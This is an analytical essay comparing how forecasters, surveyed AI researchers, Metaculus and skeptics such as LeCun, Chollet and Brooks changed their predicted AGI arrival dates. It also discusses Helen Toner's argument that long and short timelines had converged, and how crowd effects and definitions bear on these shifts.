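| AI researchers, every task | 2061 (2016) | 2047 (2023) | 14 years earlier |
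| AI researchers, every occupation | 2136 (2016) | 2116 (2023) | 20 years earlier |
| Metaculus, main question | 2060 or 2070 (2020) | November 2030 (2026) | About 30 or 40 years earlier |
| LeCun | 2068 or 2118 (2018) | Possibly 2034 (2024) | 34 or 84 years earlier |
| Erdil | 2045 or later (2025) | 2040 (2026) | At least 5 years earlier |
| Chollet | About 2034 (2024) | About 2030 (2025) | About 4 years earlier |
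| Patel | 2032 (June 2025) | 2030 (November 2026) | 2 years earlier |
| Brooks | 2200 (2018) | 2300 (2019) | 100 years later |

LeCun uses "human-level AI" to mean AI with all the capabilities of people, including physical ones, so the researchers' forecast for "every task" is the closest match. He moved his date much further than they did, but a distant date has more room to move, so the percentage cut in the predicted wait is a fairer comparison. LeCun's wait fell from at least 50 years to perhaps ten, or by 80% or more. The wait on Metaculus fell from 40 or 50 years to about four, or by some 90%. The researchers cut theirs by nearly half, from 45 years to 24. LeCun therefore moved about as much as the Metaculus crowd, though both his figures were loose remarks and the Metaculus figures are medians.

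François Chollet halved his predicted wait for AGI in about a year, whereas Metaculus forecasters made most of their change before 2025. During 2025 they moved their date later while he moved his earlier, so he can't simply have been following them. Measured from December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's date moved in the same direction as the Metaculus median, but by 5 to 15 years compared with three.

People who already expected AGI soon also moved their dates earlier. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The update defines this as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The 18-month change was smaller than Patel's, but it shortened the remaining wait by more than a third.

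Five skeptics are far too few for a meaningful average. If we use the smaller figure for LeCun and the minimum for Ege Erdil, the skeptics' predicted dates moved an average of 11 years later, entirely because of Brooks, though the median change was four years earlier.

The five also selected themselves by being willing to give a year twice, and someone who has changed their mind has more reason to give a second year than someone who hasn't. Andrew Ng still says "decades", Melanie Mitchell gives no year, and Emily Bender rejects the question. If all three had given Ford a year in 2018 and again in 2026, the typical shift might look smaller.

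### Had "long" timelines become short?

In an essay published on 1 April 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that it used to take a lot of argument to claim that human-level AI might arrive in the first half of the century. One post from 2016 used 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. People with "long" timelines replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI would arrive within, say, 30 years, so there was no need to prepare yet.

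Toner argues that by 2025, the dates given by industry leaders and traditional skeptics had converged on a range of three to twenty years, or 2028 to 2045. Work such as measuring AI's abilities and building technical expertise in government can take many years. On this view, even a skeptic's date is a reason to start that work now, and a long timeline doesn't justify dismissing advanced AI as science fiction.

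Statements that skeptics had made by that April partly support Toner's description. LeCun had said that human-level AI was quite possibly less than a decade away, and Chollet had put AGI at about ten years. Later that month, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said "2045+", which is at or beyond the end of Toner's range. But Marcus had called twenty years and fifty equally good guesses, and his firmest estimate was still "this century". Brooks's date was 2300, and Ng's was "decades". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their argument that AI's effects would take decades that same month. Toner's description fits skeptics who favour another technical route to AGI better than it fits those who think the problem is very deep or that society will be slow to adopt AI.

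One reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that long timelines had become short only in technology circles. The reader said that when someone recently asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and answered, "not in our lifetimes". The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but thought that technologists might equally underestimate how hard physics is. The results in mathematics have since made the physicists' confidence look much less safe, though a physicist's job involves more than solving problems posed by others.

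Surveys offer a better reply than an anecdote. Another forum post, whose title begins *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, cites the 2047 and 2116 dates and adds that 76% of AI experts surveyed in 2025 thought simply scaling up current methods, such as LLMs, was unlikely to produce AGI. The 76% figure doesn't really count against Toner, because it doesn't measure when another method might succeed. LeCun would agree with the 76%, and he still said "within a decade".

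The dates themselves are stronger evidence. Researchers gave 2047 in 2023, before reasoning models existed, so that estimate might have been out of date by the time Toner wrote. But the forecasting panel gave 2050 in spring 2026, for a target that leaves out physical work. A year after the essay appeared, many informed people still gave dates beyond Toner's twenty years. Also in autumn 2023, 231 experts told the Imagining the Digital Future Center whether they expected AGI by 2040, and they split almost evenly (*Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*).

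Toner was right that estimates of the time until AGI had shortened. In the same month as Toner's essay, Todd (2025) reviewed five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. He also thought AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagreed.

### Crowds, questions and definitions

Forecasters could all have moved in the same direction because they saw the same evidence or because they were following each other. An AI researcher writing in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reports a median estimate of decades until superintelligence after talking to certain colleagues, but less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. The researcher also credits o1 with a lasting move towards earlier dates, so both evidence and other forecasters can influence the same person.

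Following the crowd is a less obvious explanation for the survey results, since respondents answered in private and most didn't belong to the small group who debate timelines. Only 7.6% told Grace and colleagues that they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. But people who have hardly considered a question may be especially likely to be swayed by the news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. The effect of that publicity is impossible to separate from the effect of using ChatGPT.

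The forecasting panel asked the same people again how important AI will eventually be, so a change in who answered can't explain the shift in their answers. Between the first survey and spring 2026, the share of experts whose most likely outcome was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their original forecast. The rise came from a minority who made larger changes and from small changes that moved forecasts into that category.

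Interviewers can also make skeptics' dates look earlier. Ford asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, so people had to consider the whole future. A reporter who wants a reaction to the latest forecast asks whether AGI will arrive by 2027 or 2029, and a skeptic can answer no without giving a date. If the skeptic adds "not for at least ten years", the reporter may write a headline that AGI is ten years away. This can't have affected the surveys or Metaculus, which ask for the same kind of date every time.

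Easier definitions could have the same effect. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so the prediction has no conditions to check. Lee notes that the report otherwise grades its predictions carefully. It requires every condition of a prediction to come true, and it marked only two of its previous ten as fully correct.

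The researchers' 13-year shift can't come from an easier definition, because Grace and colleagues used the same one in 2022 and 2023. Easier definitions also explain little of the change in the five skeptics' dates. Chollet has kept his definition since 2019, and Patel gave an earlier date for a harder target. Only LeCun clearly chose an easier target, when he spoke in December 2025 of machines with near-human intelligence "or perhaps a dog's", and he had already made the large change to his predicted date by then.
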